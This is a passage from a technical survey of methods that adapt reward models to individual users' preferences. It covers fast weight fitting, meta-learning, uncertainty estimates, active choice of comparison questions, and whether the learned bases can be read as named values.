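| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Most of the gain comes within the first 30 comparisons, although the result for 30 has a 99% confidence interval of about eight points either side. With five or fewer comparisons, the personal model did worse than the shared one. Barreto and colleagues attribute this to the many combinations of likes and dislikes that fit so few choices. Singling out one of the 8,192 possible raters takes at least 13 answers, since each answer can at best halve the number of candidates.

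Ambiguity is only part of the reason the personal model fell below the shared one. RFM's adaptation loss also has no term that pulls a new user towards the average taste, which is a useful guess about anyone because the average rater in this test likes each feature more often than not. Shrinking the new user's weights towards those of the training raters should bring the accuracy after one answer close to the shared model's 62.6%. A simpler remedy is to keep using the shared reward until the user has answered about ten questions.

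Extra flexibility did not help either. When Barreto and colleagues gave their two non-linear alternatives 100 comparisons per user instead of ten, accuracy rose only to about 57%, still below the shared model's. They froze the language model while training the non-linear layers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a convex fit.

In a separate test, RFM scored 61.6% and VPL 61.5%. The test used only four simulated raters, each judging by a different criterion (helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness). The models had two to eight comparisons from each rater. All four raters had also taken part in joint training, so the test provides little evidence about new users.

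### Giving the choices to a language model

Instead of fitting weights, a developer could put the user's past choices in a language model's prompt and have the model predict the next choice. Barreto and colleagues tried this in 2025 with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two models from 2024. They gave each model ten choices made by one of the simulated raters. Both models predicted further choices no better than chance, while RFM's accuracy was 70.5%.

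Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models ignored the examples and used their own standards, which have little to do with features such as the number of adverbs. To check this, they created a user who always prefers the response that GPT-4 had scored as more helpful. Gemini predicted this user's choices with 63.4% accuracy without examples and 62.0% with ten, and GPT-4o reached 63.9% with ten. The examples made no useful difference, which supports the explanation.

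The prompt may have caused much of the failure. Its instructions were to act as an impartial judge, evaluate the quality of the responses and be as objective as possible. It presented the ten choices as previous ratings that would help the models understand the task, but left out that the ratings came from one person whose taste they should predict. The result is therefore weak evidence about what even these models could infer, and very weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

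More recent tests have used smaller models. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that infers a description of each user from past choices and gives it to Llama 3.1 8B. On unseen PRISM participants, the model scored 63.4%, compared with 64.2% for a shared reward model. *Using Context Is Not Enough* tests its fast weights on simulated users, in models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters.

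*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) trained models specifically to infer a person's reward from examples. It analysed a transformer with a single simplified attention layer, which averages the user's basis differences, multiplies the average by a fixed matrix U, and uses the result as the user's weights. For the four answers above, the average is (0.75, −0.75). This is half the gradient at zero, with the sign reversed, so the model in effect takes one step of a logistic regression, using the same U for every user in place of H⁻¹.

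Sun and colleagues prove that, for some users, such a model stays wrong even with unlimited examples. They say this is because each choice shows which response a person prefers but not by how much. But the proof concerns a model that takes a single fixed step, whereas logistic regression recomputes the probabilities after each step. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the pairs are varied enough, the regression's estimate approaches the true weights as answers accumulate, because how often a person chooses one side shows how strongly they prefer it.

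The one-step model was 93.6% accurate for simulated people similar to those in its training data, but only 78.3% accurate for people with different tastes. The accuracy of GPT-2, a full transformer, fell from 92.5% to 69.4%. Sun and colleagues then added response times. In their model of decision-making, people decide faster when the gap in reward between the options is large, and the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to that gap. Adding response times raised accuracy for people with different tastes to 89.1% for the one-step model and 87.5% for GPT-2.

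Another test used GPT-2 on real choices that 42 people made between pairs of foods. For people unlike those in training, 16 examples gave 63.1% accuracy without response times and 70.5% with them. With four examples, the figures were 58.1% and 60.5%. Response times may help less when people choose between chatbot responses, because they also depend on the length of the text and the person's reading speed.

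### Learning where to start

The examples so far took the population's weights as the starting point because they describe the average person. The average is not necessarily the best place from which to adapt. Cai and colleagues' own method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), learns starting weights w₀ from which one or a few gradient steps lead to good weights for many different people. MRM also trains the bases for this purpose. It follows an earlier technique called model-agnostic meta-learning, and training repeats three steps:

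1. Draw a few training users and split each user's comparisons into a small support set and a larger query set. Cai and colleagues used 10% for support and 90% for queries.
2. In the inner loop, treat each user as if they were new. Start from w₀ and take a gradient step on the support set: w_u = w₀ − α∇L_support(w₀), where α is the step size.
3. In the outer loop, measure the loss of w_u on the query set, and change both w₀ and the bases to reduce it.

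For a new user, only the inner step remains. The difference from joint training is that the outer loop judges w₀ by the predictions after adaptation. By the chain rule, the gradient of the query loss with respect to w₀ is

(I − αH_support) ∇L_query(w_u),

where H_support is the Hessian of the support loss at w₀. The formula includes H_support because moving the starting point also changes the step that follows.

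Taking only a few steps has much the same effect as a penalty, because it keeps the user's weights close to w₀. If w₀ is (0.6, 0.75) and α is 0.1, one step on the four earlier answers leads to (0.69, 0.51). The full fit, with a penalty centred on the same point, gave (0.81, −0.18).

MRM also gives more influence to users whose choices it predicts badly. In the outer loop, it multiplies each user's query loss L_u by σ((L_u − τ)/γ). Cai and colleagues set the threshold τ to the median loss of the users in the batch and γ to 0.5. The factor is then 0.73 for a user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold and 0.27 for one whose loss is 0.5 below it.

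Cai and colleagues tested MRM with two bases on unseen participants from PRISM and unseen workers from Reddit TL;DR. The accuracies are averages over 20 random divisions into seen and unseen users:

| Data | Shared reward model | LoRe | MRM, first-version embeddings | MRM, second-version embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% | 65.2% |
| TL;DR, 100 pairs per seen user | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% | 69.6% |
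| TL;DR, 150 pairs per seen user | 68.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 69.8% |

The paper's main reported improvement, about 1.5% over the best competitor, comes from the last column, where MRM uses embeddings from a newer version of the Skywork reward model while most competing methods used the first version. With the same embeddings, MRM beats the shared model by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points and LoRe by 0.4 to 1.8.

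Cai and colleagues tested their method on PRISM with parts of it removed. Without meta-learning, when each user's weights were trained independently, accuracy for unseen users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, the same level as LoRe. Removing the extra influence of badly predicted users lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, and replacing the bases with a single network updated in both meta-learning loops lowered it by 1.1 points.

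It is less clear whether the gain comes from better personal weights. The outer loop trains the bases and the starting weights together, so the gain may instead come from a better shared reward. Going from one basis to two improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more did not improve it further. The inner step on PRISM was also small, since Cai and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, and Adam's first step changes each weight by about that amount. But MRM's accuracy rose as new users supplied more examples, which suggests that adaptation does contribute. Testing a version that leaves every new user at w₀ would separate the two effects, but the ablation study does not include one.

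For the tenth of unseen PRISM users whom each method predicted worst, accuracy was 37.9% with MRM and 36.1% without meta-learning. Both figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing. Scores this low can occur without the models systematically misjudging these users, because each user has only a few test pairs. Some users therefore score far below average by chance, and selecting the lowest scores picks them out.

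*PerSPL* (2026) supplements a new user's few comparisons with a shared pool of responses that nobody has judged. It assigns provisional preference labels to these responses for each user, then trains the reward model repeatedly on both the real and the provisional labels. The provisional labels require no effort from the user, but they are guesses, and if the first few comparisons misrepresent the user's taste, training on labels derived from them can reinforce the mistake.

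### Estimating how certain the weights are

All these methods end with a single list of weights, which doesn't show how many answers it is based on. Shen and colleagues instead compute a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of every possible list of weights after the user's answers. They use predefined reward functions and nonnegative weights that sum to one. Their prior treats all the functions alike, so the average weights are equal before the user answers anything. Each answer then shifts the distribution.

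In simulations where users followed the assumed model and prior, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time with ten comparisons and 89.2% with 25. This shows that the computation works, but real users may not follow the model. The posterior averages also varied less between samples of answers than the unpenalised estimates did. But when Shen and colleagues used the weights to build personalised language models, simulated judges often preferred the models based on the unpenalised estimates. The posterior averages are more conservative and may personalise too little.

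Sampling from a posterior takes many computations per user. VRF avoids them by training an encoder to go directly from the answers to an approximate distribution. For a new user, Lee and colleagues locate the person in the space that VRF's users and bases share, and obtain the weights in five steps:

1. The language model converts both responses of each comparison, together with the prompt, into embeddings h⁺ and h⁻. The encoder receives their average, which reflects the content of the pair, and their difference, which reflects the direction of the choice.
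2. A two-layer network turns each comparison into a normal distribution over 64 coordinates, with a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i for each.
3. VRF multiplies these distributions together. In every coordinate, the user's mean is the average of the μ_i weighted by 1/σ_i², and the user's variance is 1/Σ_i(1/σ_i²).
4. It computes the squared Wasserstein distance between the user's distribution and that of each basis: D_k = (‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖σ_u − σ_k‖²)/64.
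5. It converts the distances to weights that are positive and sum to one: w_k = e^(−D_k/T) / Σ_j e^(−D_j/T), where the temperature T is a setting.

In the third step, suppose one comparison gives a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 in some coordinate, and another gives a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The first counts four times as much as the second, so the user's mean is 1.6, with a variance of 0.2. In the fifth step, distances of 0.2 and 1.0 give weights of 0.69 and 0.31 when T is 1. When T is 0.1, almost all the weight goes to the closer basis.

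Like MRM, VRF trains by repeatedly splitting the seen users' comparisons into a reference set, from which the encoder infers the user, and a target set, on which VRF measures the loss. The encoder thus learns from many users what a single choice usually implies. On PRISM, VRF was the most accurate method at every number of reference comparisons from one to nine. Its lead over PAL, the next best, was largest with one comparison, at 1.9 percentage points. Replacing the certainty-weighted average in the third step with a plain average lowered accuracy for unseen PRISM users from 61.6% to 60.6%.

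The formula for the user's variance contains the σ_i but not the μ_i, so two comparisons that place a user at 2 and −2 give the same variance as two that both place the user at 2. In the first case, the model becomes more certain of a position in the middle, as with the contradictory answers in the logistic regression. It therefore cannot distinguish a person with moderate tastes from one whose tastes change with the topic.

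Lee and colleagues also tested calibration, which means that choices predicted with 70% probability should occur about 70% of the time. They sorted predictions into ten bins and averaged the gap between predicted and actual frequencies, a measure called expected calibration error. They also reported the log loss, the average of −log p over the recorded choices. Lower is better for both:

| Data | Calibration error, shared model | Calibration error, VRF | Log loss, shared model | Log loss, VRF |
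|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 0.016 | 0.010 | 0.258 | 0.175 |
| PRISM | 0.084 | 0.027 | 0.686 | 0.635 |
| TL;DR, 100 pairs per seen user | 0.135 | 0.076 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| TL;DR, 150 pairs per seen user | 0.116 | 0.122 | 0.728 | 0.720 |

VRF was better calibrated except on the larger TL;DR set, where it was slightly worse. Always predicting 50% gives a log loss of 0.693. On TL;DR, the shared model's log loss was higher than that in both settings because it was far too confident, even though it ranked about 60% of pairs correctly. VRF's log loss was only slightly lower than 0.693 with 100 pairs per user, and higher with 150.

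Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to modelling uncertainty about users. But they compared VRF with a shared reward model, not with LoRe or PReF, so the test doesn't show that a distribution over users is better calibrated than a single list of weights. VRF also makes the same predictions for two users with identical weights, even if one has answered one question and the other has answered fifty. Dividing the shared model's rewards by a constant would also reduce overconfidence, and would be a useful baseline.

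VRF's advantage in speed is clearer. Estimating a user's weights took 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for PAL, LoRe and PReF, which fit them by gradient descent. VPL, which also uses an encoder, took 0.2 milliseconds. For a million users, VRF would need about ten minutes and PReF over 30 hours. These times exclude running the language model on the reference comparisons. A single user would hardly notice a tenth of a second, so the difference matters mainly to a service that updates many users often. Part of the difference in speed comes from the choice of optimiser. With 12 bases and ten comparisons, a Newton step takes a few thousand multiplications, so a direct solver for the logistic regression should need less than a millisecond too.

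## Choosing which comparisons to show a new user

Fitting a user's weights takes a fraction of a second, but the user has to read two responses to answer each comparison. A system can save the user some time by choosing the pairs whose answers reveal most about the weights.

### Why random pairs waste answers

In the logistic regression for a new user, each answer adds p(1 − p) Δφ Δφᵀ to the Hessian. If the predicted probability p is about 0.5, a pair that differs only in warmth, by two points, adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the curvature along warmth. A pair that differs by 0.2 points adds only 0.01, so it takes a hundred such answers to learn as much.

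Two responses in a random pair often differ little in their basis rewards, because language models tend to give similar responses to the same prompt. The larger differences may also be on the same few bases each time, so the user's later answers mainly confirm the earlier ones.

### PReF's selection rule

Shenfeld and colleagues choose the pairs for PReF one at a time:

1. Show the user a random pair and record the choice.
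2. Fit the weights w_t to all the answers so far, using the penalised logistic regression.
3. Compute the Hessian H of the penalised loss at w_t.
4. Give every candidate pair the score s = √(Δφᵀ H⁻¹ Δφ), which is the length of its basis difference measured with the inverse Hessian.
5. Show the pair with the highest score, record the choice and return to step 2.

H⁻¹ approximates the covariance of the estimated weights, so s is roughly the standard deviation of the pair's reward gap. The rule therefore picks the pair whose gap is most uncertain.

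In the earlier example with four answers, the first Newton step gave the weights (0.46, −0.46) on concision and warmth. At these weights, the Hessian has the rows (2.30, −0.14) and (−0.14, 2.30). Its eigenvalues, the curvatures along its two main directions, are 2.16 along (1, 1) and 2.44 along (1, −1). Lower curvature means more uncertainty, so a pair with difference (1, 1) scores higher, at 0.96, than one with difference (1, −1), at 0.91. The next pair should therefore contain one response that is both more concise and warmer than the other.

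Answers 2 and 4 already concerned this difference, but answers 1 and 3 involved larger differences, mostly along (1, −1). Whichever response the user picks in the fifth pair, refitting gives a curvature of about 2.6 along (1, 1) and 2.3 along (1, −1). The sixth pair should then make the user choose between concision and warmth.

### The confidence set behind the score

Shenfeld and colleagues derive the score from a pair's uncertainty, which they define as the largest possible error in the pair's predicted reward gap when the true weights lie in a confidence set. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains the true weights after every round.

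They start from a set that Faury and colleagues proposed in 2020, which contains every w that satisfies

(w − w_t)ᵀ H(w) (w − w_t) ≤ γ².

The radius γ grows in proportion to K log(t/δ), where t is the number of rounds. Because the Hessian changes with w, the set has an irregular shape, and finding the largest error in it is hard. PReF instead uses the Hessian at w_t throughout and enlarges the radius to some ζ to compensate. The set is then an ellipsoid, and the largest error has a simple formula:

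max |(w − w_t) · Δφ| = ζ √(Δφᵀ H⁻¹ Δφ) = ζs.

All candidate pairs share the same ζ, so ranking them requires only s.

The larger radius makes the guarantee very weak. The stated bound on ζ grows in proportion to e^K K log(t/δ), and for the eight bases that PReF used on the Attributes data, e^K is about 3,000. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge the exponential growth in a footnote, where they note that it doesn't explicitly affect which pair the rule selects and suggest that a better analysis could tighten the bound. The exponent in their proof also contains γ, which increases with the number of rounds, so the radius they derive grows even faster than the stated one. The confidence set motivates the ranking, but it is too large for developers to use in deciding when to stop asking questions.

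### Whether the most uncertain pair is the best one

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticise rules that choose pairs of responses only by the width of the confidence interval for the gap between their rewards. If that interval is wide but entirely above zero, the preferred response is already clear. They subtract the size of the predicted gap from the interval's half-width and choose the pair with the largest result.

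For the four-answer example, the two rules can be compared on four candidate pairs. The last column uses 2s as the half-width:

| Basis difference | PReF's score s | Predicted reward gap | 2s minus the size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| (1, 1) | 0.96 | 0 | 1.92 |
| (1, −1) | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| (2, −1) | 1.44 | 1.38 | 1.50 |

PReF's rule selects (2, −1), the same difference as in answer 1, because it is the longest. Zhao and Jun's rule selects (1, 1), for which the model can't predict the choice at all. PReF's theory assumes that no difference is longer than 1, but lengths can still vary below that limit, so the scale of the pairs still affects the ranking.

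Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can need far fewer answers than a rule based on width alone when the aim is to predict the preferred response in every pair. Suppose that each pair tests one of K bases, and that the user's weights are all 1 except for one small weight ε. The width-based rule spreads its questions almost evenly and needs on the order of K/ε² answers, while theirs needs on the order of K + 1/ε². With K = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,000 answers versus 110, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, most of the 110 answers go to a basis the user hardly cares about, so a personal assistant might do better to stop earlier.

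In experiments on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, selecting comparisons with the rule led to more accurate predictions of people's choices than five alternatives, including random selection and PReF's criterion. The experiments fitted one shared reward in batches of 50 comparisons, so they don't show how much the rule would help with 15 answers from one person.

Another approach keeps a probability distribution over the user's weights. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (2024) selects the comparison whose two possible answers are closest to equally likely, so either answer counts against about half of the possibilities, as in a binary search. But a 50% prediction can also mean the two responses are nearly the same. Mutual information separates these cases by taking the uncertainty about the answer and subtracting the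 average uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known. If half of the plausible weights give the first response a 0.9 probability of being picked and the other half give it 0.1, the answer provides 0.53 bits of information about the weights, but it provides none if they all give 0.5. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), which introduced VPL, uses this measure to select a whole set of questions at once.

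### Generating a pair with the wanted difference

A pool of existing responses may not contain a pair that differs in the right way, so Shenfeld and colleagues also describe how to generate one. Among all differences in basis scores of length 1, the score is highest for the eigenvector ν of H⁻¹ with the largest eigenvalue. PReF steers a language model towards one response with basis scores ν/2 and another with −ν/2, so that their difference is ν. In the example, ν is (0.71, 0.71), so the target scores are (0.35, 0.35) and (−0.35, −0.35).

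The method may select scores that no natural text has. Suppose that two basis rewards nearly always rise and fall together, as thoroughness and length might. Ordinary pairs then reveal little about how the user would trade one against the other, so this trade-off remains the most uncertain and the method keeps selecting comparisons to test it. But the uncertainty hardly matters in practice, because few responses score high on one and low on the other.

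The target also depends on the choice of bases, which is arbitrary because different sets can give identical rewards. Apart from the effect of the penalty, an existing pair has the same score under all of these sets. The eigenvector differs, because stretching a basis changes which differences have length 1, so two equivalent models can lead to different pairs.

A generated pair can also be hard to judge. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people answer unreliably when two items are nearly identical or too different to compare. Under the Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, a larger difference in the same direction makes the choice more predictable. The paper's method represents the user as an ideal point. It centres the pair on the current estimate of that point and separates the two items along the most uncertain direction,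 as PReF does, but chooses a moderate distance between them. The assumption about very different items is plausible for text, but the paper's experiments don't test it on people.

If the system can only show existing responses, replacing each target with its nearest neighbour can lose the intended difference. For instance, if the responses closest to the two targets in the example score (0.5, 0) and (−0.4, 0), the pair differs only in concision. Nadagouda and colleagues avoid this by comparing whole pairs with the target pair, by midpoint and difference, and computing the mutual information only for the best matches. For one randomly selected worker from Reddit TL;DR, this predicted choices about as well as evaluating every pair and took much less time.

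*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) generates a pool of responses to the user's own prompt, asks the user to compare some of them, and returns one response from the pool. This keeps the comparisons natural and relevant to what the user wants to know. But if all the responses in the pool are equally warm, comparing them can't reveal how much weight the user puts on warmth.

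### How many answers careful selection saves

Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF's rule with random selection on simulated users. PReF performed as well with 15 pairs chosen by the rule as with more than 40 random pairs, which is over 60% fewer. PReF's study with volunteers also used chosen pairs, but no group received random ones, so it doesn't show whether the rule would reduce the number of pairs as much for real people. The paper also doesn't compare generated pairs with pairs from a pool.

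Better comparisons make the estimated weights more accurate, but this helps only if personal weights improve predictions. Eldagla and colleagues found no improvement for new annotators on Community Alignment. They used comparisons already in the dataset, so they might have found a difference with more informative pairs.

### Giving everybody the same questions

A fixed questionnaire is a simpler alternative. Developers can choose the pairs in advance, check that they read naturally, and reuse the answers for joint training, which works better when people judge the same pairs.

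PReF's rule is closer to a fixed questionnaire than it appears. A user's answers affect the Hessian only through p(1 − p), which falls only from 0.25 to 0.16 as the predicted probability rises from 50% to 80%. In the example, setting all the weights to zero gives curvatures of 2.25 along (1, 1) and 3.25 along (1, −1), so a questionnaire written before the user had answered anything would include the same fifth question. Much of PReF's advantage over random selection may come from avoiding uninformative pairs rather than from adapting to the individual. Testing PReF against a well-designed fixed questionnaire would settle this.

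Research on questions other than comparisons suggests that adapting them to a user's earlier answers has a modest benefit. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced CAPE, which asks users to rate criteria such as humour or formal definitions instead of comparing responses. CAPE learns which ratings tend to go together from the complete profiles of earlier users. For instance, a new user who rejects a conversational tone may next get a question about formal definitions.

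Tests of CAPE used simulated users in four areas, including medicine and mathematics. The final responses were scored on a scale from 0%, for a response written without any knowledge of the user, to 100%, for one written with the user's full profile. Using the population's average preferences without asking any questions scored 72% to 82%, and CAPE scored 77% to 87% after five questions. Five adaptive questions closed 24% of the gap between the population average and the full profile, and five random ones closed 21%, so adaptive selection saved about one question out of six. Without the learned correlations between preferences, scores stayed close to the population average, so most of the gain came from those correlations.

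This saving is much smaller than PReF's, perhaps because CAPE's random questions were harder to improve on. A rating always gives a definite value for one criterion, while a random pair of responses may reveal almost nothing about the user.

*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) predicts people's answers to a survey about values from their answers to other questions. For real respondents, greedily choosing each question for its immediate benefit worked best when only a few questions were asked, but non-adaptive designs, which fix the questions in advance, could overtake it with more questions. This may be because a greedy rule relies on the model's current estimate of the person, which can be wrong, while a fixed set can cover many topics regardless of that estimate.

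### Using the population as a prior

PReF's penalty treats every direction as equally uncertain before the first answer, although the training users show which tastes actually vary. Developers can use this information by replacing the penalty with a normal prior that has the mean w̄ and covariance Σ of the training users' weights. The term βI in the Hessian then becomes Σ⁻¹, and before the first answer a pair's score is

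s = √(Δφᵀ Σ Δφ).

This is the standard deviation of the pair's reward gap across the population, so the first question is the one people differ on most. If the population is half user A and half user B from the earlier examples, with weights (1, 0.5) and (0.2, 1), a pair with difference (2, −1) has reward gaps of 1.5 and −0.6 and a score of 1.05. A pair with difference (1, 1) has gaps of 1.5 and 1.2 and a score of 0.15. Both users are likely to answer the second pair the same way, but under PReF's penalty it would still score 63% as high as the first.

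A normal distribution fits poorly if people fall into distinct groups. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), which concerns interface designs, describes a new user by a probability for each training user. After every answer, Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the chance that the training user would have made the same choice, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The same method works for weights over shared bases. Suppose a new user starts at 50% A and 50% B and picks the first response in the pair with difference (2, −1). A would have made that choice with probability 0.82 and B with probability 0.35, so the new user is now 70% A and 30% B, with average weights of (0.76, 0.65). These averages always lie between the training users' weights, so the method can't represent a taste more extreme than theirs.

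In VRF, Lee and colleagues use a prior with several peaks, one for each basis. Replacing it with a single standard normal distribution lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on the most diverse PersonalLLM users and by 1.6 points on PRISM. This suggests the shape of the prior matters, although VRF doesn't use its uncertainty estimates to choose questions.

When there are no earlier users to learn from, a language model can propose the prior. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) does this for models of choices such as which beer to buy. Before the user had made any choices, its predictions were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than with an uninformed prior. A prior learned from population data was more accurate still, mostly because of its mean, and borrowing the population's covariance changed accuracy by at most two points. The method is harder to apply to learned bases because, unlike the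 price of beer, they have no obvious meaning. Someone would have to work out what a basis measures before a language model could guess how much weight people give it.

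## Whether the learned bases can be read as values

If researchers could name each basis, users could check what a system has inferred about them, and developers could spot a basis that rewards flattery or prejudice. Papers often present the bases as if they already had names. Lee and colleagues describe VRF's bases as preference styles such as conciseness, formality or empathy, and Barreto and colleagues write that each of RFM's features can be interpreted as a criterion people use.

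### What a name claims

Calling a basis "warmth" can make three different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The label fits the basis | Several labellers who see the highest- and lowest-scoring responses choose similar labels, and agree more than they do for randomly chosen scoring functions |
| The label predicts what the basis does on new text | Someone who knows only the label can tell which of two new responses the basis scores higher |
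| People's values differ along the basis | Real people have different weights on it, each person's weight stays similar when estimated from other choices, and the weights match what people say they value |

A basis can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. For example, the label of a basis that measures factual accuracy may predict its scores perfectly even if everybody gives that basis the same weight. People may also differ reliably along a dimension that nobody can put into words.

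PRISM participants rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. Researchers could compare these ratings with the learned weights, for example by testing whether people who rated factuality highly also have a large weight on a basis labelled "factual". The labelling studies of PReF and VRF do not include this check.

### Labels written by a language model

To label PReF's dimensions, Shenfeld and colleagues score every response in the Attributes data with the learned bases and compute the principal components of the scores, the uncorrelated directions along which the scores vary most. For each component, GPT-4 reads the responses at the two ends and names the key property that separates them. A second prompt shortens the answer to a phrase such as "Informal vs. Formal" or "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". These two phrases match attributes that define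 the simulated users, and Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that PReF recovered some of those attributes.

The labels are good evidence that the components track properties of the text, but weaker evidence that they track disagreement between users. GPT-4o wrote the responses to differ in the same attributes, following instructions to display two traits in each, such as formality and verbosity. Formality would therefore be a major source of variation in the scores even if the scoring functions had learned nothing about users. Labelling the components of an untrained model would show how much the training contributes. GPT-4's instructions also state that the responses are the extremes of an unknown axis, so it will probably name a property even if no single one separates them.

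The components also depend on the choice of bases. Any invertible mixing of the bases predicts the same choices if the weights are adjusted to match. A rotation leaves the principal components unchanged, but stretching can change them. Suppose that scores for concision and warmth are uncorrelated and vary about equally. Replace them with 2 × (concision + warmth) and concision − warmth. The new scores are also nearly uncorrelated, but the first varies much more, so the principal components are now almost exactly the sum and the difference. GPT-4 would be shown short, warm replies at one end of the first component and long, cold ones at the other, and would write different labels for a model that makes identical predictions. Computing the components from the training users' predicted rewards would avoid this, because mixing doesn't change those rewards.

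Lee and colleagues start from the users instead of the responses. On PRISM, with eight bases, they take the five users closest to each basis and sample ten of their comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.6 describes what drives these users' choices, producing labels such as "conversational & natural" and "empathetic & principled". Claude then reads individual comparisons and decides which of the eight labels best explains each choice. For four example users, Lee and colleagues compare these classifications with the users' positions in VRF's learned space. One user's ten choices fall mainly under two labels, and that user lies between the two corresponding bases.

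Four chosen examples cannot show how often the labels and the positions agree. The comparison is also partly circular, because the labels come from the choices of users near each basis and the same language model then applies them. A stronger test would be to write the labels from some users' choices, then count how often the most frequent label for each of the other users belongs to the basis with that user's largest weight.

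Even a high count would not show what a basis rewards, because the labelling procedure uses only the basis's position, not the separate function that scores responses. The label describes the people near the basis, and nobody has checked whether the scoring function gives higher scores to, say, more empathetic replies.

### Testing the shared reward against named concepts

Eldagla and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by interpreting RBD's population direction, whose embedding coefficients stay the same however the bases are mixed. They fitted it to the 941 Community Alignment annotators who had at least 100 preference pairs.

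The researchers compared this direction with 11 named concepts. For each concept, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote pairs of responses that differed in that concept, such as a confident reply and a hesitant one. The concept's direction is the average embedding of the high responses minus the average embedding of the low ones. The cosine between this direction and the learned one is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The researchers used 10,000 random directions to judge which cosines were larger than chance. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random cosine is typically about 1/√4096 = 0.016 in size, so cosines beyond roughly ±0.03 are unusual.

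| Concept | Population direction | Population direction without the pretrained model's part | Pretrained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.070 | 0.252 |
| Helpfulness | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.494 |
| Fluency | 0.062 | 0.063 | −0.042 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.048 | 0.408 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.362 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.030 | −0.394 |
| Factuality | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.457 |
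| Sycophancy | −0.032 | −0.020 | −0.401 |
| Safety | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.424 |
| Values | 0.030 | 0.017 | 0.444 |
| Creativity | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.383 |

The first seven concepts pass the test. Five still pass after Eldagla and colleagues remove the component that the population direction shares with the pretrained reward model. In their table, none of the seven cosines falls by more than 36% after the removal, and fluency's rises slightly. This is evidence against the claim in their discussion that the shared component accounts for most of the alignment.

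The alignments are small. The square of the cosine between two directions gives the share of one's squared length that lies along the other, and for confidence this share is 0.6%. The seven results are also not independent, because the concept directions overlap. Together, the 11 concepts vary about as much as 3.5 independent directions would, and the directions for safety and values have a cosine of 0.98.

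But two directions with a small cosine can still produce similar scores. On Community Alignment, the population direction and the pretrained model have a cosine of only 0.05, but their scores correlate at 0.75. When the researchers fitted RBD separately to two halves of the annotators, the two population directions had a cosine of 0.37, and their scores correlated at 0.92. This can happen because embeddings vary much more along some directions than others, so two lists of coefficients can differ greatly and still rank most texts alike.

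Testing behaviour would therefore be more informative than comparing directions. The researchers could count how often the population reward scores the confident reply in a pair above the hesitant one. Christian and colleagues examine behaviour in another way, by having ten reward models score every token in the vocabulary. Eldagla and colleagues recommend their work when comparisons of directions are inconclusive.

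One control does suggest that the alignments come from people's choices. When Eldagla and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs and refitted the model, none of the concepts passed.

### The same concept from two language models

A concept direction also depends on which language model wrote the examples. Eldagla and colleagues gave two models the same instructions for six concepts and compared the resulting directions. They also split each model's examples in half and computed a direction from each half to estimate how much the directions would differ by chance.

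| Concept | Cosine between the two models' directions | Cosine between halves, for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.25 | 0.85 and 0.95 |
| Confidence | 0.76 | 0.97 and 0.95 |
| Fluency | 0.78 | 0.97 and 0.94 |
| Diversity | 0.83 | 0.96 and 0.99 |
| Formatting | 0.93 | 0.99 and 0.98 |
| Creativity | 0.95 | 0.96 and 0.98 |

The mean cosine across models is 0.67, compared with about 0.95 within a model, so chance does not explain the difference. Repetition lowers the mean, and the other five concepts average 0.85. The cosine for repetition is negative, so the two directions point slightly away from each other, although both sets of examples looked correct when the researchers read them. The negative cosine for repetition in the earlier table is therefore not reliable evidence that people dislike repetitive text.

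Even moderate disagreement matters when the alignments are this small. Let a be the population direction's cosine with the first model's concept direction, and ρ the cosine between the two models' directions. Its cosine with the second model's direction is then

ρa + √(1 − ρ²) × b,

where b is its cosine with the part of the second direction that is perpendicular to the first. For confidence, a is 0.077 and ρ is 0.76, so the first term is 0.058. If b were −0.04, the second term would be −0.026, and the result would fall to 0.032, about the level of chance. Something like this happened to diversity, which passed the test with the first model's examples but not with the second's.

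Eldagla and colleagues recommend that researchers either report which model wrote the examples or average the directions from several models. PReF and VRF also each get their labels from a single language model. Relabelling with a second model would be an easy first check on whether the names are reliable.

### Rotating towards readable axes

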